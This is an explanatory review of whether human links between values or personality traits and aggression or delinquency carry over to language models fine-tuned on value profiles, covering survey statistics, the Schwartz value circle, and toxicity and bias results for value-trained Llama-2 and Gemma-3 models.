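# Do human links between traits and behavior transfer to language models trained on those traits?

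## Traits, behavior, and what it would mean for a link to transfer

Psychologists and criminologists have found mostly weak to moderate links between people's values or personality and aggression or delinquency. More recently, computer scientists have given the same values and traits to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and checked whether the models' output changes as the human findings would suggest. If it does, the link between trait and behavior has, in some sense, transferred from people to models.

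Stimulation, for example, is a value that psychologists define as wanting excitement, novelty and challenge. Seddig and Davidov (2018), in *Values, Attitudes Toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior*, analyzed survey answers from 1,810 young adults in Duisburg, Germany. At 22, they rated statements about what mattered to them, such as looking for adventures. At 22 and again at 24, they reported whether they had hit or robbed anyone in the past year. Those who valued stimulation more tended to report more violence, with a correlation of 0.30.

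Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained copies of Meta's Llama-2 language model to answer as people with particular values would, including people who value stimulation above everything else. The stimulation model produced more discriminatory text but gave less help with illegal activity. Whether this mixed result counts for or against transfer depends on what has to match between people and models.

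### What a correlation says

A correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely two quantities move together across a set of cases. To compute it, express each person's two scores as standard deviations above or below the group's average, multiply them, and take the mean over all $n$ people:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,i}$$

The correlation $r$ lies between −1 and +1, and zero means no straight-line relation. At $r = 0.30$, the best straight-line guess for someone one standard deviation above average in stimulation is 0.30 standard deviations above average in violence. The two share $r^2$ of their variation, here 9%.

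A correlation of 0.30 leaves room for many exceptions. Only about 50 of the 1,810 people in Duisburg reported any violent offense, so nearly everyone who loved excitement reported none. The 0.30 is also probably larger than the correlation between raw scores, because it comes from a statistical model that corrects for noise in the questionnaire.

### Values and personality traits

Stimulation is one of ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives.

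| Value | What the person wants | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
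| Security | Safety, harmony, stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order of the values in the table matters because Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with universalism at the bottom of the table next to self-direction at the top. Neighboring values share a motivation, and opposite values conflict. For example, chasing novelty tends to undermine old customs. Schwartz (2022) points out in *Understanding values* that people can still pursue conflicting values, but through different acts and at different times.

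The circle also implies that if a behavior correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, the correlations should fall steadily from the first to the second in both directions around the circle. A claim about how stimulation relates to violence therefore has implications for how the other nine values relate to it. Behavior depends on how a person ranks the values against each other. Schwartz describes a game in which students divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% for every other combination of the two values.

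The Noba textbook chapter *Personality Traits* describes a personality trait as a characteristic pattern of thinking, feeling and acting that stays fairly stable over time. A value is something a person wants, and someone can value creativity without being creative. This difference doesn't matter for most questions about transfer, so "trait" can refer to both.

The most widely used description of personality, the Big Five, has five dimensions. Macmillan's *The Big Five Traits* defines openness as an orientation toward complex ideas and varied experience, and conscientiousness as a tendency to control impulses and follow social rules. Extraversion is an energetic approach to the social and material world, agreeableness is a prosocial orientation toward others, and neuroticism is a tendency to experience negative emotions.

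Researchers on aggression add the Dark Triad, which consists of narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others) and psychopathy (impulsivity and thrill-seeking with little empathy or anxiety). In *The Dark Triad of personality*, Paulhus and Williams (2002) measured all three traits in a non-clinical sample of 245 psychology students. The traits correlated with each other at between 0.25 and 0.50, and low agreeableness was the only Big Five trait they shared. This overlap makes it hard to give a model just one of them.

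### Giving a model a trait

"Conditioning" covers the three common ways to give a model a trait. One of these is prompting, which puts an instruction before the task and leaves the model unchanged. For example, one prompt in *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and goes on to mention status, dominance and control.

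Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen text, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model in two stages, first to write arguments on social issues that fit a target set of values, and then to state how far it agreed with value-related statements. They did this for 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extremes, which put one value or one group of values at the top of a six-point scale and all the others at the bottom. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey.

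Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers typically run the model on text that expresses the trait and on text that expresses its opposite, take the average difference in activations, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model is writing.

Papers often call a model "value-aligned", meaning only that its answers fit a chosen set of values. A model that closely fits a profile that ranks power highly may be quite unsafe. A good fit also shows little on its own. Choi and colleagues checked theirs with a 40-item values questionnaire, which is sensible but close to what the second stage of training had taught.

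The behavior measures match their human counterparts even less closely. Choi and colleagues sent their models hundreds of harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the responses, on one of the two test sets using a scale from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). Yehudai and colleagues used questionnaires about donating, helping and everyday habits, along with a game in which the player weighs personal gain against a gift to charity. None of these tests measured physical violence. The nearest human counterpart to answering a harmful request is probably advising someone else who plans the harm, which the Duisburg survey did not ask about. Text that approves of violence looks more like an attitude than an act, and Seddig and Davidov measured the two separately.

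### Four grades of transfer

"The same link appears in models" can mean at least four things, some much harder to establish than others.

Sign agreement is the weakest test of transfer. It requires only that the link have the same direction in models as in people. If the human correlation between stimulation and violence is +0.30, a model correlation of +0.05 or +0.80 passes, and −0.10 fails. A single sign would match by chance half the time. If ten values were independent, eight or more signs would match by chance only about 5% of the time. But neighboring values on the circle tend to go together, so matching signs are weaker evidence than the 5% figure suggests.

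Profile agreement concerns the pattern across many links. Here are some invented numbers for the link between four values and violent content:

| | Stimulation | Power | Security | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Model A | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Model B | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

One can measure the match by correlating a model's row with the human row. This correlation is exactly 1 for both model A and model B, even though B has the wrong sign for security and universalism, because a correlation between two lists does not change when someone adds a constant to one of them or multiplies it by a positive number. Yehudai and colleagues use the same method on a larger scale, correlating the list of all human value-behavior correlations with the list of all the model ones. A row like B's could easily occur in practice, for example if researchers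 compare every conditioned model with the original and any kind of conditioning makes a model less likely to refuse. Anyone who finds a high profile score therefore also needs to check the signs.

A human link and a model link agree in size if their correlations are similar. If the correlation is +0.30 in people, +0.28 in models agrees and +0.90 does not. But the size of a correlation depends on how much the trait varies in the sample. Suppose that a one-unit rise in stimulation has the same effect on violence in people and in models, and that everything else adds the same amount of noise. If the trait varies three times as widely among the models, because researchers chose extreme profiles, a correlation of 0.30 in people becomes about 0.69 in models, even though the effect is the same. A fair comparison has to state both effects per unit of the trait, on a scale that means the same thing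 for a person and a model, and it isn't obvious that any existing questionnaire provides such a scale.

The strongest grade is agreement in process, meaning that the link arises in the same way in models as in people. No single number captures this. Seddig and Davidov tested an account in which a person's values shape their attitude toward violence, and that attitude shapes what they do. For the value of stimulation, the link ran entirely through attitudes. A model might work somewhat like that, with a goal that changes how it evaluates an act. Or it might have learned from novels and news reports that thrill-seekers get into fights, and write what fits that pattern. Both processes could produce the same signs, profile and sizes. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about their models' internal psychological states.

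### Differences between people and changes to one system

All four comparisons involve two kinds of evidence that bear on different questions. Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, distinguished experimenters, who study variation they create themselves, from correlational psychologists, who study variation that already exists between individuals, groups and species. Most human findings on traits and aggression are correlational, while conditioning a model is an experiment.

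People who differ in a trait also differ in other ways. Schwartz reports that among more than 35,000 respondents in 20 countries, stimulation correlates at −0.37 with age and −0.09 with being female. Violence also declines with age. Suppose its correlation with age is −0.30 (an invented figure) and stimulation has no effect on violence. Stimulation and violence would still correlate at about +0.11 in a sample of mixed ages, because young people score higher on both.

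Age can't explain the Duisburg result, since the participants were all about the same age, and the link between sex and stimulation looks too weak to produce 0.30 by itself. Upbringing, friends and neighborhood remain possible causes. Causation could also run the other way, with violent people coming to care less about harm and changing their values to match. Seddig and Davidov measured values only once and state that they did not test causality.

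A single correlation can have several possible explanations. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* discusses an example from the psychologist Richters, a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behavior. Marital discord could cause antisocial behavior, or the reverse, and in either case the effect could be direct or indirect. The two could also cause each other, directly or indirectly, or a third variable could cause both. Richters objects to the usual assumption that only one of these seven explanations can be right, because different explanations may hold for different people.

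A real causal effect can fail to show up in comparisons between people, or show up reversed. Borsboom et al. (2009) illustrate this with coffee and neuroticism. Suppose every cup raises anyone's neuroticism by one point. Anna starts at 10, drinks one cup, and ends at 11. Ben starts at 4, drinks five cups, and ends at 9. Coffee makes both of them more neurotic, yet Ben drinks more and is less neurotic than Anna. This is because comparing them mixes the effect of coffee with everything else that differs between them.

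Conditioning removes most of that. Choi and colleagues started every copy from the same Llama-2 model, which has no age, sex or childhood, so a systematic difference in output between the copies is an effect of the conditioning, though not necessarily of the trait alone. Fine-tuning on arguments that favor stimulation also teaches whatever else those arguments contain. A profile from a real survey respondent includes that person's whole set of priorities, so a high regard for stimulation may come with, say, a low regard for security. And a model conditioned to write as a thrill-seeker may well write as a young man would, in which case age and sex still influence the output through the text the model learned from.

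A link can therefore be real in people and absent in models. A rough neighborhood might produce both a taste for excitement and violence in people, while conditioning gives the model only the taste for excitement. The trait might cause the behavior in people, but through an effect that depends on adrenaline, alcohol or an audience of friends. Or the model might refuse every harmful request regardless of its values, which leaves no variation in behavior for a trait to explain.

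A model can also show a link that is weak or absent in people. Writers may associate a trait with violence far more strongly than the facts warrant, and a model trained on their work would pick up the association. Conditioning can also push a trait well beyond the range found in people and produce effects that no survey could detect. In either case, the mismatch would not show that the human finding was wrong or that the conditioning had failed.

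The closer human counterpart to conditioning is an experiment that changes how active a value is in someone and then observes their behavior. Schwartz cites experiments by Verplanken and Holland, who made particular values more accessible to participants and found that behavior followed, at least for values that were already important to them. But the studies that researchers usually compare with language models look at people who already differed when the study began.

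## What human studies find about values, personality and antisocial behavior

Much research on values and crime groups violence with theft and other offenses. Seddig and Davidov studied violence separately and reported how it correlates with the basic values, so we start with their Duisburg survey.

### Violence in Duisburg

The survey began in 2002 with 3,910 seventh-graders from 40 of the city's 57 schools. Seddig and Davidov used the 1,810 who answered in both 2011 and 2013. The share of men had fallen from 51% to 38% by then, which may make the links with violence look weaker than they are.

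Participants rated 21 statements from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (fully applies), with three statements for universalism and two for each of the other values. Answers about tradition and conformity overlapped so much that the researchers merged the two values. Participants also reported their own violence and rated how harmful it was to hit someone in the face, intimidate someone and rob someone. Those who saw less harm had a more positive attitude toward violence.

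| Value | Correlation with positive attitude toward violence | Correlation with violent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Benevolence | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Tradition/conformity | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| Security | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Power | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Achievement | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Hedonism | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Self-direction | −0.14 | 0.00 |

People who prioritize others or social order tend to be less violent, and people who value stimulation tend to be more violent. The correlations of violence with valuing power, achievement, hedonism and self-direction are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

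The figures in the last column depend on the about 50 participants who reported any violence. Because there were so few cases, Seddig and Davidov ran a separate model for each of the nine values. Stimulation and power correlate at 0.44, and separate models can't show whether stimulation would still predict violence among people who value power equally.

Statistical corrections also raise the correlations. One adjusts for reliability, which is roughly the share of variation in a score that isn't noise and was only 0.51 for stimulation. This correction divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so the 0.30 correlation between stimulation and reported violence would be about 0.21 without it. The models also treat each yes-or-no answer about violence as a sign of an underlying tendency that varies smoothly between people. When 3% of people answer yes, a correlation with that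 tendency is about 2.6 times as large as one with the answer itself. If the 0.30 includes both corrections, as seems likely, the uncorrected correlation is about 0.08.

### The path through attitudes

Seddig and Davidov found that values were linked to violence both directly and through attitudes, although they had expected values to affect violence only through attitudes. For example, someone who cares about other people's welfare would see hitting as harmful and therefore not hit anyone. In the model for universalism, a one-standard-deviation increase in universalism was associated with 0.40 standard deviations less approval of violence, and the same increase in approval was associated with 0.24 standard deviations more violence. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between universalism and violence of about −0.10, compared with a direct link of −0.15. Benevolence, tradition/conformity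 and security also had significant direct links with violence, each larger than the corresponding indirect link.

For stimulation and power, the researchers found a significant path through attitudes and no significant direct path. They concluded that attitudes account for the whole link, but their estimates support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. The direct path for stimulation is 0.14, almost as large as the one for universalism and nearly three times the 0.05 that runs through attitudes. It is not significant because its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is larger (0.105, against 0.082 for universalism). The direct path and the path through attitudes also add up to only 0.19, well short of 0.30, probably because the estimate for a value measured with two questions changes depending on what else is in the model.

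So anyone who wants to know whether a language model reproduces the human process has only a rough idea of what that process is.

### The wave around the value circle

A cosine wave describes the steady rise and fall of correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts around the value circle:

$$r(\theta) = a + b\cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

Here $\theta$ is a value's position on the circle in degrees, $\varphi$ is the position where the correlation peaks, $b$ is the height of the wave, and $a$ shifts all the correlations up or down equally. The cosine measures how closely a value's direction on the circle matches that of the motive a behavior serves. It is 1 for a value that points the same way, 0 for a value at a right angle, and −1 for the opposite value.

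Merging tradition and conformity leaves nine values, which are 40° apart if evenly spaced. If universalism is at 0°, the rest follow in the order of the table above, with power at 160°, hedonism at 240° and stimulation at 280°.

Seddig and Davidov found this pattern only in part. The correlations for achievement and hedonism are lower than those for power and stimulation, when they should rise steadily from power to stimulation. Stimulation has the highest correlation and universalism the lowest, but only self-direction separates them on the circle, when they should be on opposite sides. The researchers suggest that violence has two separate motives, dominance and thrill-seeking, either of which is enough by itself.

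This explanation has a mathematical problem because two waves of this kind add up to a single wave with one peak. If the wish for dominance produced a wave that peaks at power, and thrill-seeking produced an equally high one that peaks at stimulation, their sum would peak halfway between, at 220°, among the values where the Duisburg correlations dip. Two motives can produce two peaks only if each is tied to its own value more narrowly than the circle implies.

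Chance alone might explain the dip. A least-squares fit of the formula to the nine correlations gives $a = -0.05$, $b = 0.24$ and $\varphi = 243°$, and this wave accounts for about 68% of their variation. The correlations for power and stimulation are about 0.17 and 0.16 above the wave, and those for universalism and achievement are 0.15 and 0.13 below it. The standard errors of the direct paths from values to violence range from 0.07 to about 0.11, so gaps of this size aren't very surprising with 50 violent participants.

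Researchers can also use value theory to explain many results after the fact. Seddig and Davidov predicted that achievement and self-direction would have no effect on attitudes toward violence. When both had small negative effects, the researchers explained that successful people follow conventional standards and that people don't pursue freedom by every means. Both explanations are plausible, but a small positive effect of achievement would have been just as easy to explain, since the researchers had already noted that violence can serve ambition.

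### The disagreement about hedonism

The fitted wave peaks almost exactly at hedonism, even though hedonism had no significant link with violence in Duisburg. *A closer look at personal values and delinquency* (Borg, Hermann and Bilsky, 2017) used two representative German surveys and found that values had wave-like correlations with attitudes to delinquency, delinquent behavior and its perceived risks. Hedonism and stimulation were the best positive predictors, while the best negative ones were tradition, conformity and "peace of mind" (a value outside Schwartz's ten). Seddig and Davidov cite similar results from two German cities, and a study of adolescents in the Bahamas in which hedonism was associated with fighting.

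The studies may disagree because they measured different behaviors. Delinquency includes many acts that are more enjoyable than robbery, and Seddig and Davidov argue that most people find violence unpleasant. But the Bahamian result counts against this explanation because it involved fighting, which is also violent.

Age might matter more than gender. In *Utilizing personal values to explain people's attitudes towards legal norms*, Bilsky, Borg and Hermann (2022) analyzed four studies on crime prevention and found that values predict acceptance of legal norms in the expected wave-shaped pattern across values, more strongly among people who had committed offenses than among those who hadn't. Controlling for gender didn't change the pattern, but controlling for age did. Participants in the Duisburg study were all about the same age, but in a representative survey, youth could explain some of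 the link between hedonism and delinquency.

The questionnaires differed as well. In *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values*, Borg, Hermann and colleagues compared Schwartz's questionnaire with a German one that sociologists developed independently. Both produce similar value circles when analyzed in the same way, so the choice of questionnaire probably explains less than age does. The Duisburg estimate for hedonism, 0.11, is also uncertain enough that the true correlation could be 0.25.

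### Cheating, fraud and other offenses

The largest collection of data concerns dishonesty. *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, a meta-analysis by Feldman, Chao and colleagues, pooled 12 samples totaling 105,928 people, who mostly judged how acceptable acts such as tax cheating, bribery or taking credit for a colleague's work are. After correction for measurement noise, acceptance correlated at 0.31 with self-enhancement, 0.20 with openness to change, −0.25 with self-transcendence and −0.26 with conservation. About 97% of the people came from two international surveys, which asked about only three and four unethical acts respectively.

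Power had the strongest positive correlation of any single value, 0.24. But if the four groups of values sit at right angles on the circle, the wave that best fits their correlations peaks between self-enhancement and openness to change, where Schwartz places hedonism. So dishonesty and violence both correlate most positively with about the same side of the circle, although hedonism is not the strongest single value for either.

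Feldman and colleagues also scored how well their results fit a wave, with 0.8 counting as strong. The fit was 0.62 for a standard wave that contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence, and 0.14 for one that contrasts conservation with openness. It was 0.88 for a wave of their own, with its low point spread over both self-transcendence and conservation. A high score means less when researchers can choose where the peak goes or which values to count. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, the correlations between values and neuroticism scores did not reliably fit a wave until the researchers left out benevolence.

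Feldman and colleagues also gave people a chance to cheat, since someone who judges a bribe acceptable may not take one. They paid 135 online workers in India 10 cents for a survey and offered 2 cents more to anyone who lived in the European Union. The workers believed that nobody could check where they were. Claiming to live in the EU correlated at 0.20 with self-enhancement and −0.20 with conservation, both weaker than the correlations with attitudes. Self-transcendence had no clear correlation with the lie, which the researchers had predicted because the lie hurt nobody in particular. In the Duisburg study, where every offense had a victim, universalism had the strongest link to offending.

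Goossen, Johansson Sevä and Larsson (2016), in *Basic human values and white-collar crime*, pooled surveys from 14 European countries and compared people's values with their self-reported tax evasion, insurance fraud and bribery. People who valued universalism and benevolence were less likely to have committed each of the three, while those who valued stimulation, or power and achievement, were more likely. Results for the other values were less consistent, particularly for bribery. Because the study combined power with achievement, it doesn't show which of them matters. Achievement had no link with violence in Duisburg, but perhaps people who want success are willing to cheat on their taxes even though they see nothing to gain from violence.

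Studies also differ on which side of the circle matters more. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used four datasets with 176,216 people from 78 countries and found consistently larger effects for caring about others than for self-interest. In Feldman and colleagues' data, however, self-enhancement had the largest correlation. *Protective Factors for Antisocial Behavior in Youth* (Gubbels, Assink and van der Put, 2023) combined results on 77 kinds of factors that might protect young people against antisocial behavior. Those with the largest effects, with correlations stronger than −0.20, included self-transcendence and conservative values, agreeableness, parental control and well-behaved friends. Values therefore predict antisocial behavior about as well as the better-known factors do.

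In *Values of Personal Wellbeing and of Harming Society*, Elizur (1979) compared delinquent and non-delinquent youths in Israel and found no major differences in their values. A correlation of 0.2 is easy to miss when comparing two groups, so this result contradicts later findings only slightly.

### Personality traits

The findings for the Big Five are more consistent. Jones, Miller and Lynam (2011) combined 53 studies in *Personality, Antisocial Behavior, and Aggression*. Agreeableness had a moderate link with less antisocial behavior and less aggression. Conscientious people were also less antisocial and aggressive, and neurotic people were more so, but both of these links were weaker. Extraversion and openness went with slightly less aggression but had no significant link with antisocial behavior in general.

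Two later meta-analyses mostly agree. *Using Bayesian methods to update and expand the meta-analytic evidence* (2019) covers 12 kinds of antisocial behavior. Low agreeableness and low conscientiousness predicted all of them except child molestation, while the importance of neuroticism varied with the behavior. *FFM facets and their relations with different forms of antisocial behavior* (Vize, Miller and Lynam, 2018) covers facets, the narrower traits that make up each of the Big Five. The facets of agreeableness and conscientiousness had the most consistent links to antisocial behavior, but the size of the effects varied across behaviors such as physical aggression, spreading rumors and nonviolent offenses.

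By the usual rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large.

| Trait | Aggression questionnaire, 839 people | Disposition to anger, meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.46 | −0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.05 |

The middle column comes from *How the Big Five personality traits related to aggression*, which also reports correlations of 0.37 for neuroticism and −0.05 (not significant) for openness. The last column comes from *A meta-analysis on individual differences in primary emotional systems and Big Five*, which combines about 20 studies. Both sets of figures compare one questionnaire with another, and neither measures actual behavior.

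These estimates are probably too high for behavior, partly because the questionnaires overlap. The facets that Jones and colleagues list as having the strongest links include angry hostility, a facet of neuroticism, and compliance, a facet of agreeableness that is roughly a tendency to give way in a conflict. We would expect people who describe themselves as hostile and unyielding to also describe themselves as aggressive. The overlap can be worse for psychopathy. *Trait aggression is associated with five‐factor personality traits in males* points out that the criteria for psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder draw on a person's history of aggression, so using them to explain aggression is circular.

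Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researcher sees the behavior. In a typical one, participants choose how loud a blast of noise to give an opponent. Hyatt, Zeichner and Miller (2019), in *Laboratory Aggression and Personality Traits*, collected 123 effects from 54 studies of laboratory aggression. Low agreeableness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism all predicted aggression, with small to moderate effects, and impulsivity had a smaller effect. The link with agreeableness therefore appears in observed behavior as well as in how people describe themselves. However, a blast of noise is much less serious than an assault.

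Conscientiousness is a less dependable protection against antisocial behavior. Blickle (2006) compared high-ranking white-collar offenders in business with a control group and found that the offenders were more conscientious. They also scored higher on hedonism and narcissism and lower on self-control. Conscientiousness keeps most people out of trouble, but it doesn't protect against this kind of crime, perhaps because complicated fraud takes planning and attention to detail.

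The results on values and on personality should not count as two independent confirmations. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that the two correlate in ways that make sense, though mostly not strongly. *Values and the Dark Side* (2026), a meta-analysis of 34 studies on the Dark Triad, found that people high in these traits put more weight on self-enhancement and openness to change and less on self-transcendence and conservation. Feldman and colleagues found the same pattern for dishonesty. When a person is callous, values power and approves of cheating, three questionnaires may each be measuring the same disposition.

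### Who reports the aggression, and what comes first

In most of this research, the same person reports both the trait and the behavior. Someone who likes to appear tough, or who admits to unflattering things more readily, will score higher on both. This can create or inflate a correlation, a problem psychologists call shared-method bias.

*Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents* (Ohana, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much the correlation between values and aggression depends on who reports the aggression. The study followed 180 adolescents in Israel whose families had recently arrived from the former Soviet Union. In four rounds, six months apart, the adolescents reported on their values and their own aggression, and a parent reported on the adolescent's aggression. Self-enhancement correlated with self-reported aggression at between 0.36 and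 0.39 in every round. Its correlations with parent-reported aggression were 0.03, 0.19, 0.25 and 0.20.

On average, the link was less than half as strong when someone else reported the behavior. Shared-method bias is probably only part of the reason. Parents don't see what happens at school, and the two questionnaires asked about different things. The adolescents' version focused more on exclusion and rudeness, while the parents' version included fights and bullying. The two reports correlated at only 0.02 in the first round and never above 0.27 within any round. It isn't clear which report is more accurate.

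In *The interplay between values and aggression in adolescence*, Benish-Weisman asked 678 Israeli adolescents over three years which of their classmates were aggressive. According to Seddig and Davidov's summary, aggression correlated positively with self-enhancement and openness to change, and negatively with self-transcendence and conservation. These correlations have the same signs as those found when other sources report the aggression. Rubel-Lifschitz, Benish-Weisman and colleagues, in *The revealing effect of power*, described links between values and adolescent aggression as low to moderate and found that they depend on the adolescent's popularity.

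Ohana and colleagues also tested whether values predict later changes in aggression or the reverse. Adolescents who reported more aggression came to value self-enhancement and openness to change more, and self-transcendence less. They also seemed to value conservation less, though this was less certain. None of the values predicted a later change in aggression. When the researchers used parents' reports, only the rise in self-enhancement remained. They suggest that people infer their values partly from their own behavior, so an adolescent who pushes others around may conclude that status matters to them.

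This is one small study of families under unusual strain. Average aggression hardly changed over the two years, but adolescents differed significantly in how their self-reported aggression changed, so values could have predicted those differences. In the parents' reports, the differences in change were not significant, so the lack of an effect from values there is weaker evidence. Other research has found effects of values on behavior, and Ohana and colleagues cite Benish-Weisman's study for effects in both directions. But if a good part of the human correlation comes from behavior influencing values, it is odd to look for the same correlation in a language model that researchers have given a value and then tested for behavior, because conditioning can only reveal an effect of the trait on the behavior.

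Research on adult offenders has similar gaps, even though the field already has several meta-analyses. The 2025 systematic review *Association(s) between five-factor model and dark triad traits and offending behaviour* recommends that future studies report effect sizes, use control variables and rely on objective records of offenses.

### Using the human results as a benchmark

The direction of each link is the safest part of the human evidence to compare with a model. Universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security are associated with less violence, and stimulation with more. Power is probably also associated with more violence. It had no significant direct link in Duisburg, but several other studies connect it with violence or cheating. The direction is unsettled for hedonism, achievement and self-direction, so a model's results on these values shouldn't count for or against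 it. The null result for self-direction in Duisburg is particularly uninformative because the measure's reliability was only 0.33.

Merging tradition and conformity leaves six signs. If the signs were independent, a model would match all six by chance once in 64 tries. But if conditioning always produces a wave centered on zero, with its peak at a random place on the circle, all six match whenever the peak falls between 210° and 250°, which happens one time in nine. In that case, six matching signs would be only modest evidence that the model has learned anything specific about violence.

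The sizes of human correlations are much harder to use. The correlation for the same link can be 0.30 or about 0.08 depending on the statistical corrections, and 0.37 or 0.03 depending on who reports the aggression. A researcher who compares a model's correlation with one of these figures has to say which one and why.

Differences in how a trait relates to each behavior might make a better test of transfer than the sign or size of any one link. In people, self-transcendence goes with less violence against victims but made no clear difference to a two-cent lie that hurt nobody in particular, while conservation was linked to less of both. A model that had only learned that kind people behave well would probably show less antisocial behavior of every kind. If a model conditioned on self-transcendence refused to help with an assault but was no more honest than usual about a trivial bonus, its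 match with the human pattern would be much harder to attribute to chance.

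## Models fine-tuned on human values and tested for harmful output

Choi and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the human surveys. In place of respondents, they used 154 copies of Llama-2 7B, each with a different value profile, and checked which values were associated with harmful answers.

### Choosing the profiles

Each of the 14 extreme profiles has one value or group of values at 6 and the rest at 1. For each one, the researchers added the profiles of the 10 European Social Survey respondents who came closest to it. These 140 added profiles come from real people but are not a representative sample.

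The choice of profiles affects every average across the models. Eleven of the 14 extreme profiles score 1 on both benevolence and universalism, and the respondents probably lean the same way as the extreme profiles they resemble. If the human correlations hold, a group of people selected this way would be somewhat more antisocial than the general population. A high average level of harm across the 154 models could therefore partly reflect which profiles were chosen.

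### The Value Injection Method

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) developed the training method in *From Values to Opinions* to predict how people with known values would behave and answer other survey questions. It uses a public set of about 8,000 arguments on social issues. Each argument has a conclusion, a stance for or against it, a reason, and labels for the values the reason expresses.

Suppose one argument against a ban on base jumping is that adults should be free to choose their own thrills, and it is labeled with the values stimulation and self-direction. In the first stage, the method finds the target profile's lowest rating among the labeled values. If this rating reaches a threshold, the model learns to write "I would say" followed by the argument, and otherwise "I would not say". The idea is that people are unlikely to make an argument that rests partly on something they don't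 care about.

Oddly, the rule can teach a model with an extreme profile to reject arguments that express its highest value. The profile with only stimulation at 6 has self-direction at 1, so the model learns that it would not make the argument about thrills, which also expresses self-direction. It learns to endorse only arguments that express stimulation and no other value, probably a small share of the 8,000.

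In the second stage, the model reads an argument, names a value the argument expresses, and picks one of six answers from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". The correct answer is the target profile's rating of that value. The method rounds fractional ratings up or down at random, so 5.2 becomes 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest. Kang and colleagues trained on both tasks at once, whereas Choi and colleagues describe training on one after the other.

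### Checking the values

To check the training, Choi and colleagues had each model fill in a values questionnaire and computed a normalized mean squared error. This puts all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between the model's rating $\hat{y}_v$ and the target $y_v$ over the ten values:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v=1}^{10}\left(\hat{y}_v - y_v\right)^2$$

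The average error was 0.0759, compared with 0.1079 when a prompt described the profile instead. The square root of 0.0759 is about 0.28, or a typical miss of 1.4 points on the six-point scale, against 1.6 points for prompting. This is a fairly loose fit. On a profile with one value at 6 and the rest at 1, a model that rated all ten values at 1 would miss the only high value and still have an error of only 0.1.

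The questionnaire is also a poor check on the first stage. Kang and colleagues compared training on both tasks with training on each alone, using milder profiles. Training on both gave a questionnaire error of 0.034, and training on the rating task alone gave 0.053. Training on the argument task alone gave 0.182, hardly better than the 0.189 from only putting the profile and value definitions in the prompt. So a low error mostly shows that a model has learned to fill in rating scales. Responding to harmful requests requires free text, which is closer to what the argument task teaches.

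### Toxicity and bias

In two of their tests, Choi and colleagues had models complete unfinished sentences. In the toxicity test, each model completed 3,000 toxic openings ten times each, and a classifier called Perspective scored the completions. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the ten completions scored 0.5 or higher. The bias test used 17,700 openings that mention someone from a socially disfavored group, and a second classifier recorded how often the completion was negative about them.

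For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on four datasets that have nothing to do with values.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Negative completions about disfavored groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained on dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
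| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The comparison rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning makes Llama-2 more toxic. Fine-tuning on instructions or grammar correction cut toxicity by roughly two thirds, and fine-tuning on summaries left it about the same. The training arguments weren't toxic themselves. Perspective scored only 5 of more than 8,000 above 50% for toxicity, and none above 70%.

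The bias results are less specific to value training. Every kind of fine-tuning made completions more negative about disfavored groups, and training on summaries did so more than training on values. The researchers repeated this test with 56 profiles on two sizes of Google's newer Gemma-3 model. Value training raised the share of negative completions from 6.8% to 19.6% in the 1-billion-weight version, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the 27-billion-weight version.

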